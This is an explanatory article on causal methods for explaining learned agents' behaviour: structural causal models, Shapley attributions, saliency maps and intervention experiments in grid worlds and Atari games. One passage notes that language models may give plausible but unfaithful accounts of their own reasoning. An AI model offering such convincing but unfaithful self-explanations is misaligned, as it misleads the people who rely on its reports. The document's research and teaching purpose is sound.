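# Counterfactual Explanation and Credit Assignment for Learned Agents

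## What does it mean to say what caused an agent's behaviour?

Counterfactual explanation and credit assignment are methods for working out why a learned agent acted as it did and what its actions caused. An *agent* here is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes to collect more reward in future. Others are language models with tools, whose actions might be web searches or edits to a file. Nobody writes such a system's rules by hand, so when it does something surprising, there is no line of code to look up for the reason.

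A self-driving car makes a convenient example. Several times a second it takes in camera images and its own speed, and it accelerates, holds steady or brakes. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One drive is an episode, and the full record of the episode (observations, actions and rewards, in order) is a *trajectory*. Suppose the designers set the reward at −1 for each step on the road, +10 for arriving, and −100 for a collision, which ends the drive. The *return* from a point t in the episode is the total reward that follows it, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

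Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A car that spends two more steps on the road and then arrives receives rewards of −1, −1 and +10. Its return is 8 without discounting (γ = 1), or 6.2 with γ = 0.9.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a crossing. We can ask whether it braked because of a pedestrian, the wet road or a shadow shaped like a child. *Variable attribution* answers this kind of question by assigning the choice to features of the situation or to quantities inside the network. We can also ask what the braking did, such as whether it prevented a collision or only made the passengers late. This is a question of *credit assignment*, which traces an outcome back to the actions that led to it.

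The causes of an agent's behaviour are easy to confuse with the causes of its outcome and with the features that predict that outcome, but the three can be completely different. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a vehicle that navigates by road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the sign explains the turn. But the left-hand route is equally long, so the sign didn't affect how far the vehicle travelled. The signs also show distances, which don't affect the trip because the vehicle ignores them, but an onlooker could still use them to accurately predict how long it will take.

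### Seeing the light and switching it on

A simple example shows how correlation complicates explanations. A car brakes at a crossing if and only if a pedestrian is present, which happens on 20% of its approaches. A separate sensor controls a warning light on the dashboard, which correctly indicates whether a pedestrian is present 95% of the time. The light is in the camera's view, but the car's policy does not use it.

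Someone who has only the car's logs, with no record of pedestrians, would find that the car brakes more than sixty times as often when the light is on as when it is off. The light is on in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23 of all approaches. Approaches with both a pedestrian and a lit light make up 0.19 of the total, so the probability of braking when the light is on is 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83. The light is off in the other 0.77, and approaches with a pedestrian but no lit light make up 0.01 of the total, so the probability of braking when the light is off is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 0.01. Yet if a technician switches the light on or off by hand, the probability of braking stays at 0.2 either way.

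Describing precisely how the two cases differ requires a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The car's model has three equations.

- Pedestrian = U₁, where U₁ is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.
- Light = Pedestrian if U₂ = 0, and the opposite of Pedestrian if U₂ = 1, where U₂ (a sensor fault) is 1 with probability 0.05.
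- Brake = Pedestrian.

U₁ and U₂ are the *exogenous noise*, the chance inputs that nothing else in the model affects. They are the only source of randomness, so their values determine everything else. Here the two are independent. If a cause that the model leaves out, such as fog, affected both the sensor and the number of people out walking, the noise terms would be correlated, and the association between light and pedestrian would partly reflect the fog.

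An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Switching the light on, written do(Light = 1), replaces the second equation with "Light = 1". The third equation doesn't include the light, so braking is unaffected and P(Brake = 1 | do(Light = 1)) = 0.2. Conditioning on Light = 1 instead keeps all three equations and discards the approaches on which the light was off. Most of the remaining approaches have a pedestrian in them, so P(Brake = 1 | Light = 1) ≈ 0.83. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine: the barometer's reading is good evidence about the pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

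Another kind of question, called a *counterfactual*, is about what would have happened in this particular episode if one thing had been different and the same chance events had occurred. Questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals can all have different answers, even for the same car and the same light.

| Kind of question | Asked about the car | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is braking when the light is on? | 0.83 |
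| Intervention | How likely is braking if someone switches the light on? | 0.2 |
| Counterfactual | The light was on and the car braked. How likely is it that the car would have braked with the light off? | 1 |

The last answer is 1 because we can infer from the braking that a pedestrian was there. With the light off, the pedestrian would still have been there, and the car would still have stopped.

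A crossing needs only three equations, while a whole episode needs many more of the same form. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) treats every state, observation, action and reward as a variable with its own equation, and moves the environment's randomness into independent noise terms. The paper notes that this rewriting is always possible. The equations may still be unknown, however, and the paper adds that access to the full model is often impractical.

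Would a real agent ever get mixed up with a warning light? Some do, and then the light really is the cause. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Their motivating case is a car with a dashboard indicator that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that copies this driver can learn to brake only when the indicator is already on, which fits the recordings nicely and is hopeless on the road. (Their indicator is an effect of braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the indicator, which is the arrangement at the crossing above.)

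To test for the problem, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what the policy could observe in standard control tasks and Atari games. The policies still matched held-out expert data almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, they either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without the previous action, or never did as well. The paper also includes driving results from Wang and colleagues, in which a policy that could observe the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that couldn't, but did worse on collisions, scoring 6.49 against 3.38.

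Suppose one car at the crossing brakes for pedestrians and another brakes for the light. On ordinary approaches they do the same thing 95% of the time, but "It braked because the light was on" is true only of the second car. Switching the light by hand distinguishes them, because the first car still brakes 20% of the time while the second brakes exactly when the light is on. Logs could also distinguish them if they record pedestrians and include enough approaches on which the light was wrong. If the light were never wrong, the two cars would behave identically in the logs, and collecting more logs would not help.

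### What would have happened

Calculating a counterfactual involves inferring the noise from what happened, changing one variable, and recomputing the rest. Kaddour and colleagues call these three steps abduction, action and prediction.

In one odd approach from the log, the light was off and the car braked anyway. To work out what would have happened without a pedestrian, we start with abduction. The car brakes only for pedestrians, so a pedestrian was there, and the light was off, so the sensor was faulty on this approach (U₂ = 1). In the action step, we replace the pedestrian's equation with "Pedestrian = 0" and keep the fault. In the prediction step, we run the equations again. A faulty sensor turns the light on at an empty crossing, so in this episode the light would certainly have come on without the pedestrian, and the car would have driven through.

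In the corresponding intervention, someone keeps pedestrians off the crossing while the car makes a fresh approach, and the light comes on with probability 0.05. The counterfactual changes the same variable in the same way and differs only in keeping the sensor fault from the original episode, which the intervention samples again. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), which uses counterfactuals to improve policies, describes the aim as "keeping everything else the same", and in a structural causal model "everything else" includes the noise.

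In credit assignment, the variable we change is an action. Suppose the car braked, the pedestrian then walked across without looking up, and the car went on to collect its return of 8. To find what braking contributed, we change the action to "keep driving" and leave the pedestrian walking as before. The recording after the braking supports this choice because it shows that the pedestrian wasn't going to jump clear. In the counterfactual, the car hits the pedestrian and the return is −100, so braking raised the return by 108.

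*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes direct from counterfactual prediction in models that generate video of what follows a car's action. A direct prediction uses only the history and the alternative action. A counterfactual prediction also uses the recording of what followed in reality, so that the other road users move as they did. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this helps with credit assignment: the real and imagined episodes share the same chance events, so any difference in return is due to the action.

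A counterfactual answer is only as good as the abduction. If the recording had stopped when the car did, it wouldn't show whether the pedestrian would have jumped clear, and abduction would return a range of possibilities to average over. The equations also have to be right, and data may not determine them. According to *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), data that determine associations almost never determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

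### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is *faithful* when it names what the behaviour or outcome depended on, so that a person who relies on it will correctly predict the effect of changes. "The car brakes because the light comes on" is unfaithful for the car that brakes for pedestrians, because it wrongly implies that unplugging the light would stop the braking. The explanation is still very persuasive because it is short, it mentions a device built to warn of pedestrians, and the logged cases that support it outnumber those that don't by sixty to one.

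In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and they argue that researchers often mistake it for faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because an implausible one would at least raise doubts.

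Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing whether an explanation is faithful by asking people to rate it or by checking whether it helps them do better work. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They challenge the second test with an imagined system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the system reached its answer. The case is far-fetched, but its point is hard to dispute. If explanations look better when the model is right, they will help users, whatever they leave out.

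This matters more for language models because they give fluent reasons on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation, and observes that most evaluations of such explanations measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

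An explanation simpler than the network loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than require it to be perfect. For example, "it brakes for pedestrians" might hold in daylight and fail at dusk, but someone who knows where it fails can still use it. Their definition of faithfulness is slightly stricter than the one above because it concerns the model's reasoning process, and two networks could in principle respond identically to every change while computing differently inside.

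### Dividing an effect among several causes

Changing one thing at a time runs into trouble when several things act together. Beechey and colleagues use a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Suppose all three vote in favour. Take away any one party and the other two still carry the vote, so the one-at-a-time test gives every party zero credit for something they plainly did between them. (Which of them was the *actual cause* of a particular result is a problem of its own.)

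The *Shapley value* gets round this by counting what each party adds to every possible group of the others. Call the parties players, let n be their number, and let v(C) be the outcome that a group C achieves on its own. The share of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of players in the group. The right-hand bracket is what i adds by joining. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. In other words, let the players walk in one at a time in a random order, note how much the outcome changes when i comes through the door, and average over all the orders. In the parliament any two parties make a majority, so whoever arrives second swings the vote. Each party arrives second in a third of the orders. All three get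 1/3, including the one with two seats.

The shares sum to 1 because Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, v(all players) − v(no players). This property is called *efficiency*. Shapley values also satisfy linearity (the values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the values), symmetry (players who always add the same amount get the same share) and nullity (a player who never adds anything gets nothing). The Shapley value is the only division that has all four properties.

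To explain an agent's action, we can treat the features of its situation as the players and the probability of that action as the outcome. Then v(C) is supposed to be the probability of the action when the agent has only some of its inputs, but a policy needs all of them. Beechey and colleagues show that the credit each feature gets depends on how the agent would act with partial information. They compare two vehicles at their first junction, each certain to turn right when it can read the whole sign. The first turns right if it can see the direction and otherwise turns at random. The second turns right if it can see either the direction or the distance, and turns at random if it sees neither. In both cases, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The direction gets all 0.5 of the credit for the first vehicle, while the direction and distance get 0.25 each for the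 second.

The two main ways of filling in missing features can divide credit differently, as the crossing example shows. In an approach where a pedestrian was present, the light was on and the car braked, the probability of braking is 0.2 with neither feature known and 1 with both, so the two features share a credit of 0.8. The conditional version fills in a missing feature from what usually accompanies the known ones. If only the light is known to be on, a pedestrian is likely, and the probability of braking is 0.83. The light's share is then ½ × (0.83 − 0.2) + ½ × (1 − 1), or about 0.31, and the pedestrian's is 0.49. The interventional version sets the known features and draws the missing ones independently of them. Setting only the light leaves the probability of braking at 0.2, so the light's share is 0 and the pedestrian's is 0.8.

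Both divisions add up to 0.8, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either. A set of attributions can sum correctly and still give more than a third of the credit to a light that the policy ignores.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove this failure using a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. When the two inputs always match, the conditional version still gives credit to the second. They conclude that the interventional version is the right one and point out that it needs no causal model of the outside world, only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output. Beechey and colleagues nevertheless mostly use the conditional version, which measures the information that a feature carries about the action. That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from what the action depended on. *Local Additive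 Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who presents Shapley values name the version.

The interventional version is better suited to a faithful explanation in the sense used here. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that breaking the connection between features means running the model on combinations that it rarely or never met in training. For example, a pedestrian appears with the light off on only one approach in a hundred. The car with the simple rule handles this combination, but a neural network that has hardly seen it might do anything, and the attribution would reflect that behaviour.

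## What do correlational attributions show about an agent?

A *correlational attribution* assigns importance based on a statistical association or a learned prediction, without testing what a change would do. One example is concluding from the logs that the car at the crossing brakes because of its warning light. Another is using a language model to identify the step where things went wrong from an agent's transcript. For agents that play video games, the usual evidence is a *saliency map*, a heat map over the screen that marks the areas to which the agent's network is most sensitive. Researchers compare the bright areas with what the agent does and propose an explanation that fits both.

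### Heat maps of a game screen

A typical game-playing network takes in a stack of recent frames, computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each action, and turns the logits into probabilities. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested three ways of measuring how much a part of the screen matters to the network's output.

Jacobian saliency computes the derivative ∂zₐ/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ and each action's logit zₐ. This is the rate at which the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the saliency map. Perturbation saliency blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the screen. Object saliency finds a whole object, such as the ball or an enemy, by comparing the screen with a stored picture of it. It then paints over the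 object in the background colour and records the change in the network's *Q-values*, which are its estimates of the return from each action.

These maps are therefore only partly correlational. Blurring a patch and running the network again is an intervention on the pixels, and the resulting map accurately records how the network responds to blur. But people who use the maps want to know about balls, bricks and enemies, and the edits rarely match any change that could occur in the game. A smudged ball never appears in Breakout, so the network's response to one may be a poor guide to its response to a real ball. Atrey and colleagues call such edits *distortions*, because they change the pixels but not the state of the game. The correlational step comes afterwards, when an observer sees a bright patch over an enemy, sees the agent dodge, and infers that it dodged because it had noticed the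 enemy.

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers to find out how often researchers make this kind of inference. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also gave a reason for its behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", because the bright region moved from the other cars to the mileage display near the end of a race. Another, which would be hard to disprove with any observation, was that an agent in a submarine game noticed a diver and mistook it for an enemy.

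A test can be simple, as in one of the three exceptions. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the path. The agent went past without eating it.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three claims. They wrote each claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, and this results in some behaviour. They tested the claims in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and have the game redraw the screen. If the saliency map reflects a concept that the agent has learned, the bright region should follow the concept when it moves.

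In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents are known to open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball up to the top layers. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, but Atrey and colleagues showed that this is poor evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When they shifted the wall sideways, leaving the tunnel intact, the bright region faded if the wall moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't produce a mirrored map either. They conclude that the agent has not learned to aim at tunnels in general, which goes slightly further than the evidence, because they measured where the map was bright and not where the agent sent the ball.

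In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps were often as bright over the displayed score as over the player's character. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to track how far along its usual route it was. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, so the agent did depend on the score. But the maps stayed almost the same as in an unaltered game, so someone who had only the maps could not have distinguished a game that was going well from one in which a false score was about to cause the agent's death.

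The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four alterations. Even the highest of these accounts for less than 8% of the variation. For perturbation maps the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02, and for gradient maps they were a little under 0.3. (The paper's text calls all but one of the object-saliency correlations statistically insignificant, but its table of results shows three of the four as significant. Over about a thousand time steps, even a weak correlation will usually pass that test.)

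The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. In object maps from 1,000 recorded frames, salience correlated significantly with distance for two of the five enemies, and the two correlations had opposite signs. Moving the enemies nearer or farther by hand had no detectable effect.

In the perturbation maps for the recorded frames, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations between brightness and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one showed a significant effect, and it was weak (−0.13). As in the warning light example, the pattern seems to mostly disappear under intervention. However, the enemy that showed an effect also had the largest sample, so the experiment might have missed small effects for the others.

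Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but someone still has to test it. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, so it isn't enough to establish how often maps mislead. It does show that a confident interpretation of a map can fail when someone moves the objects in the game.

### Filling in the features the agent can't see

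Shapley values remove some of the guesswork of reading a heat map, but filling in missing features can again produce unrealistic inputs. At the crossing, conditional Shapley values credited a light that the car ignores, while interventional ones did not.

Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version because it matches a real operation on the program:

E[Y | do(X_C = x_C)] = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]

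where f is the program, Y is its output, C is the set of known features, and the average runs over the ordinary joint distribution of the others. This has an amusing consequence for SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators defined it with conditional averages, found those hard to compute, and used interventional averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity all along, and that attempts to "improve" it would make it worse.

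They also compared the two versions on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, and found smaller errors with the interventional version. This is weaker support than it seems, because they defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from its average. Interventional Shapley values give exactly that for a linear function, so the conditional version could not have done better.

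The main argument for conditional values is that they use only realistic inputs. The road-sign vehicle of Beechey and colleagues only ever meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Interventional values, unlike conditional ones, also depend on how the vehicle responds to "right, 2 miles", and a neural network's response to that sign might be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues also prove that the conditional average is the closest to the original policy, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the known features. They doubt that giving zero credit to unused features is much of an advantage, since neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly.

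*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for how the features affect each other in the world. Setting a known feature changes the missing features downstream of it and leaves the others as they were. At the crossing, putting a pedestrian on the road usually turns the light on, but switching on the light has no effect on whether a pedestrian is there. The table shows the credit for braking under each version, for the car that brakes for pedestrians and the car that brakes for the light.

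| Version | Car that brakes for pedestrians | Car that brakes for the light |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | pedestrian 0.49, light 0.31 | pedestrian 0.36, light 0.41 |
| Interventional | pedestrian 0.80, light 0 | pedestrian 0, light 0.77 |
| Causal | pedestrian 0.80, light 0 | pedestrian 0.36, light 0.41 |

For the car that brakes for the light, the causal version gives the pedestrian 0.36 even though the policy never uses the pedestrian directly. This is reasonable because a pedestrian who steps onto the crossing makes this car brake, by way of the light. *Causal Shapley Values* separates direct from indirect contributions, and here the pedestrian's is entirely indirect. The conditional version gives the same numbers for this car, but it also credits the light for the other car, where the light has no direct or indirect effect. But the causal version, unlike the interventional one, requires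 somebody to know which features cause which.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The Shapley values discussed so far divide the probability of an action among features. Many researchers have instead applied Shapley values to an agent's *value function*, its learned estimate of the return from each state. Training algorithms often include such a function, called a critic. The resulting Shapley values divide this estimate among the features, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that they do not measure how much each feature contributes to the agent's success.

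Their example is a small grid in which the agent starts in the lower of two rows and the goal lies beyond the upper one. The best move from every square is north. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, so the predicted return is 8.5 if the agent's position is unknown. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5. But an agent that couldn't see its row would still go north and collect 8, so seeing the row contributes nothing to its performance.

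Attributions can also miss features that the agent needs. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) between two perfect players, every game is a draw, so the value function predicts zero everywhere and every square gets zero credit. Yet when the opponent has two in a row, an agent that couldn't see those two marks might fail to block and lose. In both examples, the feature is hidden only from the value function, which predicts the results of a policy that can still see everything. To measure the feature's effect on performance, we have to hide it from the policy and see how well the agent does without it.

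Beechey and colleagues built the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) around this point. The 2025 version uses the same features as players in three games, which differ in what a set C of known features achieves in a state s.

- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over the states that the agent visits and that match s on the known features.
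- For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in s, and follows its usual policy everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(C) is the average estimated return over the states that match s on the known features.

The road-sign vehicle shows how the answers differ. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on arrival, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Suppose it follows the arrow when it can see it and otherwise turns at random. At the first junction, the arrow gets no credit because either turn leads to a return of 8. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip with a return of −1, so guessing gives an average of 4, and the arrow gets credit for all 5 points of the difference.

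Those figures assume that we know how the vehicle acts with partial information. SVERL usually estimates this behaviour with conditional averages, which give the arrow and the distance 2.5 points each. The "2 miles" sign always comes with a left arrow, so the distance alone is enough to work out which way the vehicle turned. The explanation of the outcome therefore gives half the credit to a number that the vehicle never uses. Beechey and colleagues allow the interventional version to be used instead, which would return all 5 points to the arrow in this example.

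A feature can help an outcome while lowering the prediction of it. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. It learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possibilities. The clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return because it narrows the choice. But it gets negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only BB, and the next guess would have been certain to succeed. An explanation is therefore of little use here unless the reader knows which quantity is being divided.

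Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. With 36 features, that is almost 69 billion for every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. One network takes a state with random features hidden and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look identical once some features are hidden, so the best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the v(C) that SVERL needs for behaviour. Another network learns to output the Shapley values for any state in a single pass. Explaining outcomes requires an extra network to estimate the return for each combination of state and hidden features.

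In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to check exactly, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, but errors accumulated when one network learned from another's estimates. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, with about as much training as on somewhat smaller versions. Nobody can check those answers against exact values. A low training error for the final network shows only that it reproduces the estimates it learned from, which could be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek note that user studies are still needed to test whether the explanations help anyone.

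### What the attributions cannot determine

Even if we had exact interventional Shapley values, a positive value for speed would not, in general, mean that the car is more likely to brake if it goes a little faster. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and also proves that the value may be no better than a coin toss for predicting whether going faster makes braking more likely.

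Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a *baseline*, which is a chosen distribution of reference inputs. It is *linear*, in their sense, if a model that simply adds up separate functions of each feature always gives a feature the credit that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. (Conditional Shapley values fail the linearity condition when features are correlated, because they give credit to features whose own function is zero. The theorem therefore concerns the version that did better at the crossing.)

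A policy with one input, speed, shows how the proof works. Two cars are travelling at 30 km/h, and both have a braking logit of 2. Between 25 and 35 km/h, the first car's logit rises with speed and the second car's falls. With only one feature, completeness requires the credit for speed to be 2 minus the average logit over the baseline. If we adjust how the cars respond at motorway speeds until both averages are 1, speed gets a credit of +1 in both cars. Other adjustments could make both credits 0 or −5. We therefore can't tell from the credit whether a car's logit rises or falls with speed near 30 km/h, because the credit also depends on how the car responds at speeds far from 30 km/h.

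The general result needs two further conditions. First, the feature's possible range must be wider than the neighbourhood, and the baseline must give some probability to values in that range but outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with any continuous function made of two linear pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem does not cover binary features like the pedestrian and the light, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

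Under these conditions, take any two candidate behaviours, such as "rises with speed" and "falls with speed", and any rule for choosing between them on the basis of the credit alone. *Specificity* is the probability that the rule accepts the first candidate when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that it chooses the second when that is true, each in the worst case over the possible models. The theorem states that

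specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. So a positive credit doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a credit of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

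For a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail outside the worst case, in simple functions and in trained networks. For f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they show that for suitable baselines the sign of the credit disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and at detecting whether the output responds to a feature at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple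 tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. None of these networks was an agent acting in an environment, but a policy is the same kind of function, and the theorem applies to its logits.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the feature and running the model repeatedly. Switching the warning light by hand was a test of this kind.

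## How can one test which variables an agent's choice depends on?

The most direct way to test whether an agent's choice depends on a variable is to change the variable and see whether the choice changes. Clinical trials use the same idea, and testing an agent this way requires similar care.

To test whether a self-driving car is more likely to brake when its warning light is on, an experimenter can send the car towards the crossing many times and toss a coin each time to decide whether the light is on, whatever the sensor detects. The coin toss breaks every link between the light and the things that usually accompany it, including those nobody thought of. The experimenter then compares how often the car brakes with the light on and with it off, and checks what else the switch altered. For example, if the light reflects off the windscreen, the car might be reacting to the glare.

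The experiment needs enough runs to rule out luck. If the car brakes on a fifth of its approaches and makes 1,000 approaches in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 0.018, so a difference of less than about 0.035 could easily be chance. In a simulator, one can do better by running every approach twice with the same random seed, so that the same pedestrians appear at the same moments and only the light differs. If the seed fixes all the randomness, a car that ignores the light will behave identically in both runs, so a single mismatch shows that changing the light had an effect.

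### Agents that look alike until a cue moves

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) ran experiments of this kind on small agents in grid worlds. Their simulator can rewind an episode, change something and continue from there.

In one experiment, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and looks for a reward pill at the end of one of the two arms. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A was trained in mazes where the pill was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B was trained in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents almost always reach the pill in mazes like A's, so watching them there can't show whether they follow the pill or the floor. To separate these cues, the researchers moved the pill at random without changing the floor. They also set the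 floor at random.

| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The pill is on the left and nobody intervenes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| The researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| The researchers lay the floor that meant "left" in A's training | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A chooses an arm based on the floor, so when the pill's position is independent of the floor, A finds the pill about half the time, while B still goes straight to it. (The paper's text pairs the left arm with sand and its table pairs it with grass, but the pattern is the same either way.) The figure of 0.996 probably means that the agent never went wrong. The researchers started each count from a flat prior, which is like adding one imaginary run for each possible result, so a perfect record over 250 runs, a quarter of their 1,000, would give 251/252, or 0.996.

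They calculated the effect of placing the pill with the *adjustment formula*:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

where T is the arm that the agent chooses, R is the pill's position and F is the floor. Ordinary conditioning would weight each floor by how often it accompanies a pill on the left. The formula weights it by how common it is overall. This requires knowing what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor indicates right, which never happens in A's training mazes. Someone has to create that combination.

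Sometimes the variable to change is one the agent controls, such as its position. In another maze, a tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, where the tile is no longer visible. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both finish at the correct end at least 97.7% of the time. Déletang and colleagues suspected that an agent could manage without memory by walking along the wall on the correct side, so that its position stored the information. When they pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still finished correctly 99.6% of the time, but the one without memory did so 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

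The answer can also depend on which values the experimenter tries. Déletang and colleagues placed a reward in a square room for two agents, one of which had trained only with rewards in the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, both agents collected it more than 98% of the time. When the researchers moved it, the southern-trained agent's success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north, while the other agent's hardly changed. Moving the reward only within the southern quarter would not have revealed this difference.

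These experiments make the method look easier than it is, because the researchers had built the flaws into the agents and a grid world contains few possible causes of an agent's behaviour. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they don't know how to automate it.

### The smallest change that alters the choice

One way to form hypotheses about which variables matter is to look for a *counterfactual state*, a situation where the agent would choose a different action but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. For example, if a car brakes at a crossing but would have driven on if the pedestrian weren't there, the empty crossing is a counterfactual state.

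Searching for the smallest pixel change that changes the agent's choice doesn't work well for game screens, because imperceptible noise can be enough to change a network's output. The search has to be limited to screens that look like the game. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this for Atari agents by training several networks.

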